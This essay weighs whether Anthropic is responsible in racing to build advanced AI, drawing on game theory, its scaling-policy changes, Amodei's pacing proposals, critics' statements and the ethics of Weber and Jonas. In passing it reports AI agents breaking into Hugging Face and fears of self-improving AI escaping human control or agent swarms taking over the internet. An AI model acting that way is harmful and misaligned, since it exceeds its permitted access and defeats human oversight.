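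In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him explaining that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes it "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain it. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced models, and the others would continue if Anthropic closed.

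This is good evidence that no single company can stop AI, but companies and governments may still be able to slow it together. In June 2026 Anthropic itself proposed that leading developers find a coordinated way to pause (*Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They would have had little reason to ask if they thought nobody could control the pace of AI development.

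Timing also matters. A company that brought dangerous AI forward from 2032 to 2029 could not excuse itself by saying that AI would have come eventually, just as a poisoner cannot excuse a murder by saying that the victim would have died eventually.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who would do better if both stayed silent, but who each gain by betraying the other. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that keep racing. But the comparison holds only if a company would still want to race after its rivals had stopped. Someone who thinks the race could kill their own family should prefer that everyone slow down, and will slow down if they can be sure that the others have. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players need a way to check on one another, which is much easier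 to solve than changing what they want.

### How careful is the careful company?

Anthropic can point to some evidence that it takes more care than its rivals. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It now also publishes reports that assess the overall risk and explain why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other leading developer does this in a structured way. But they also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports.

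Some critics deny that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says it has always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current systems do. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". His remark is evidence of how much trust some researchers have lost in the company, but he does not compare its safeguards with those of its rivals.

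Even if Anthropic is more careful than the others, it may not be careful enough, just as the most careful of several drivers racing down an icy road may still be going much too fast. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence suggests that Anthropic could be in this position.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has influenced others. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say that these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the company, also credits it with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks. But having a framework does not prove that a company's models are safer, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their promises because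 Anthropic weakened its own.

### Speeding up the race

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, though he says it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it does not need to lead, and that by trying to lead it pushes others to race harder.

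The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist, so by accepting he would probably slow the research. The founders of Anthropic, however, added another company to the race rather than taking anyone's place. The founders of OpenAI had done the same when they set out to be a better choice than Google.

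Algebra shows how the four premises fit together. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if the company stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *q* of leading. The chance of catastrophe is then *c* if it leads and *d* if a rival does. Joining lowers the chance of catastrophe only if *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d* is less than *r*.

Suppose *r* is 20%, *c* is 10% and the company has an even chance of leading. If its rivals behave as they would have anyway, *d* is also 20%, and the total risk falls to 15%. But if the extra competition leaves rivals less time for safety and raises *d* to 35%, the total risk becomes 22.5%. The company has made a catastrophe more likely, even though it is much more careful than its rivals. The company could also lower *d* by setting a good example, as Amodei hopes.

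These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Rivals had their own commercial reasons to hurry, so it would be wrong to blame Anthropic for the whole race. But because the company profits from believing that *d* is low, there is good reason to want someone else to estimate it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. The company committed to pausing development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready. It dropped this commitment in the version it released on 24 February 2026.

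According to Williams and Freund, it gave two main reasons. First, if it stopped while others went on, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a new level, since doing so could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

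The old promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In a later version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the levels without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

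Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to publish the risk reports every three to six months and to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. But it turned its stricter security standard, meant to keep foreign governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty to a promise the company would not have kept. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks.

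The change is honest, which is better than a false promise, but it weakens the argument from competition. One reason to want careful people in the lead is that they would stop where careless people would not. A company that will keep building as long as its rivals are worse gives up much of that advantage, and if every company reasons this way, none will stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself and would lose a great deal of money if it stopped.

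### A slowdown of 14 days

In September Amodei changed his position on speed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

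He proposed three steps. The first was to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did. The second and third steps, which depend on other people, were an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and an agreement with authoritarian governments.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model more capable than any before it before using that model in research to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company was also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

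Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's pacing to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when only stopping is safe. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days come to between 12 and 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. By Amodei's own estimate, what Anthropic has done alone is far too little, though it has given up some time for safety when no law required it.

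Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause research at once to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if China was determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

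### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". They include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace, as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible and others who want to stop it.

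The Center also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as a core advantage, of weakening its safety policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Constantin (2026) sets out these charges in *'Not a safe AI company'*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reads the company's share prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan.

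Ten days later an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record to Nolan, saying it had wanted to prove that a careful developer could also make money, and to get its rivals competing on safety. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Anthropic had said that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it also pointed to its safety policy, which by then no longer contained the promise to pause.

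The spokesperson offered a general defence and did not answer the three charges. Amodei's essay of 30 November bears on the charge about lobbying, though it does not show what the company's lobbyists did earlier. In it he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and limits on speed, and he says these laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm.

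The signatories are less fair when they say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, since it announced February's changes and explained them at length. They also do not say what would happen if Anthropic stopped competing. Warning about a danger while building it is inconsistent only if building makes the danger worse. Anthropic denies that it does, so a critic has to dispute the four premises.

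### Judged by Weber's ethic

Weber allowed politicians to use dangerous means, so he would not have condemned a company merely for building something it fears. But his ethic of responsibility requires people to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including how other people's predictable failings contribute to those results. Amodei foresees that Anthropic speeds up other AI companies. If a rival skips a safety test while hurrying to catch up with Claude, the rival is to blame, but Anthropic must still answer for its part in creating the pressure to hurry.

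Some scholars read Weber in a way that would make it harder to hold AI companies responsible. Gräb-Schmidt, Menga and Schlenker (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility*, use his definition to illustrate a "liability model", in which people are responsible for a result that would not have occurred if they had acted differently. They observe that this model fails when so many people contribute that no single person could have prevented the result, or when economic and social structures leave people little room to act differently. AI companies can make both excuses by saying that others would have built the technology and that the market gave them no choice.

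Gräb-Schmidt and colleagues are right about the weakness of the model, but they stretch Weber's text to fit it. In his lecture, Weber says that people must answer for foreseeable results, without requiring that they could have prevented those results alone. Politicians rarely cause anything alone. A company cannot clear itself by pointing to others, just as the people who each poured a dose of poison into the lake cannot.

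Applying the ethic to a company is also a stretch, though a reasonable one. Weber was describing individuals who lead states, and he did not say who may question them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company more or less indefinitely, so few people could force them to answer for their decisions, and if the worst happened, nobody would be left to try. A developer who takes Weber seriously must therefore give an account beforehand, to people who can check it and have the power to say no. Outside evaluators can check it, but Anthropic has not given them the power to stop a model.

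Weber also warned about character. He distrusted people who called for one last act of violence to end all violence, and a company that races to make the race safe is asking for similar trust. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, sees the danger in a company convincing itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". These warnings do not prove Anthropic wrong, because Weber's ethic contains no rule for deciding when a good end justifies a dangerous means. A founder who had honestly examined the four premises could follow that ethic and still build the technology.

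### Judged by Jonas's

Jonas is stricter and holds that nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better. This applies only to well-founded dangers, but a company whose own safety researchers put the chance of extinction above 10% can hardly dismiss the danger as imaginary.

Whether building AI is responsible then depends on why the company is building it. In his September essay, Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Jonas would have treated these two reasons quite differently.

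- Cures and prosperity are improvements. Jonas's ban applies to them directly, however large they are.
- Keeping AI from authoritarian governments would avert a great evil, but Jonas would not let even a statesman resisting enslavement risk all of humanity. On his view this reason fails too, unless those governments would themselves put humanity's existence at risk.
- Preventing a careless rival from destroying humanity is the only reason that might pass. It resembles the case of the plague and the risky vaccine, where refusing the risk would also mean the end.

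One can test which reason a company is acting on by asking what it would do if everyone else agreed to stop. A company that builds only to prevent something worse would want to stop too, while one that builds for the benefits would want to continue. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If he thought it only infeasible, he could claim to be building just to avert a disaster, but he also thinks it undesirable, partly because of AI's "great benefits", so at least part of his case is about gain. Lifland's plan fits the aim of preventing something worse better, because he would build only after a serious attempt to stop everyone had failed.

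The same test can count in Amodei's favour. He wants the law to slow every company, including his own, and someone who cared only about winning would not ask for that. But a leading company may profit from a rule that holds its rivals back, so his motives are hard to judge from his proposals alone.

Jonas's theory can also be applied to organisations. Wojewoda's *The Ethics of Responsibility* (2025) combines it with the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's work to explain how responsibility disappears when organisations rely on intelligent machines. People come to treat decisions as technical matters of efficiency with no moral side, and employees become cogs. This could happen inside an AI company, where an engineer who makes a model train faster may think only about the deadline.

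But Wojewoda's subject is the everyday use of machines, and Jonas meant his ban for threats to humanity's existence, so it wouldn't justify stopping a bank from buying software. Jonas's idea that people must care for whatever is vulnerable and in their power fits everyday use much better, since it applies to a nurse or an engineer as well as to a government. Wojewoda also adopts Feenberg's view that people can reshape a technological system that shapes them. If that is right, the claim that "AI is coming anyway" is partly a prediction about what its builders will choose to do.

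### The cost of waiting

Many people think that delay is the irresponsible choice. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he thinks of delay in terms of the particular people it would harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. People who want to move fast also point out that AI may be one of the best defences against attacks by other AI systems, so waiting could leave everyone less safe.

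But the same arithmetic can support waiting. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. On these figures, a year's delay would be justified if it reduced the risk from 10% to 9.9%. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by almost 0.4 points. Someone who put the whole risk at one in a million should not wait, because removing it entirely would save only 8,000 lives on average.

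What people would do with the time therefore matters a great deal. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to show how dangerous ones behave. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He may be right about research, but lawmakers could have used a pause in 2023, since California's first law on catastrophic AI risks took effect only in 2026.

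The sick and the healthy also have different things to gain and lose. A woman of seventy with an incurable cancer might accept a 5% chance of disaster for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might refuse a 0.1% chance. AI companies are taking the risk for all of them without their agreement. A government that imposed a year-long pause would also be deciding for all of them, and it would have to answer to the woman for the treatment she did not get in time and show her what researchers had done with the year.
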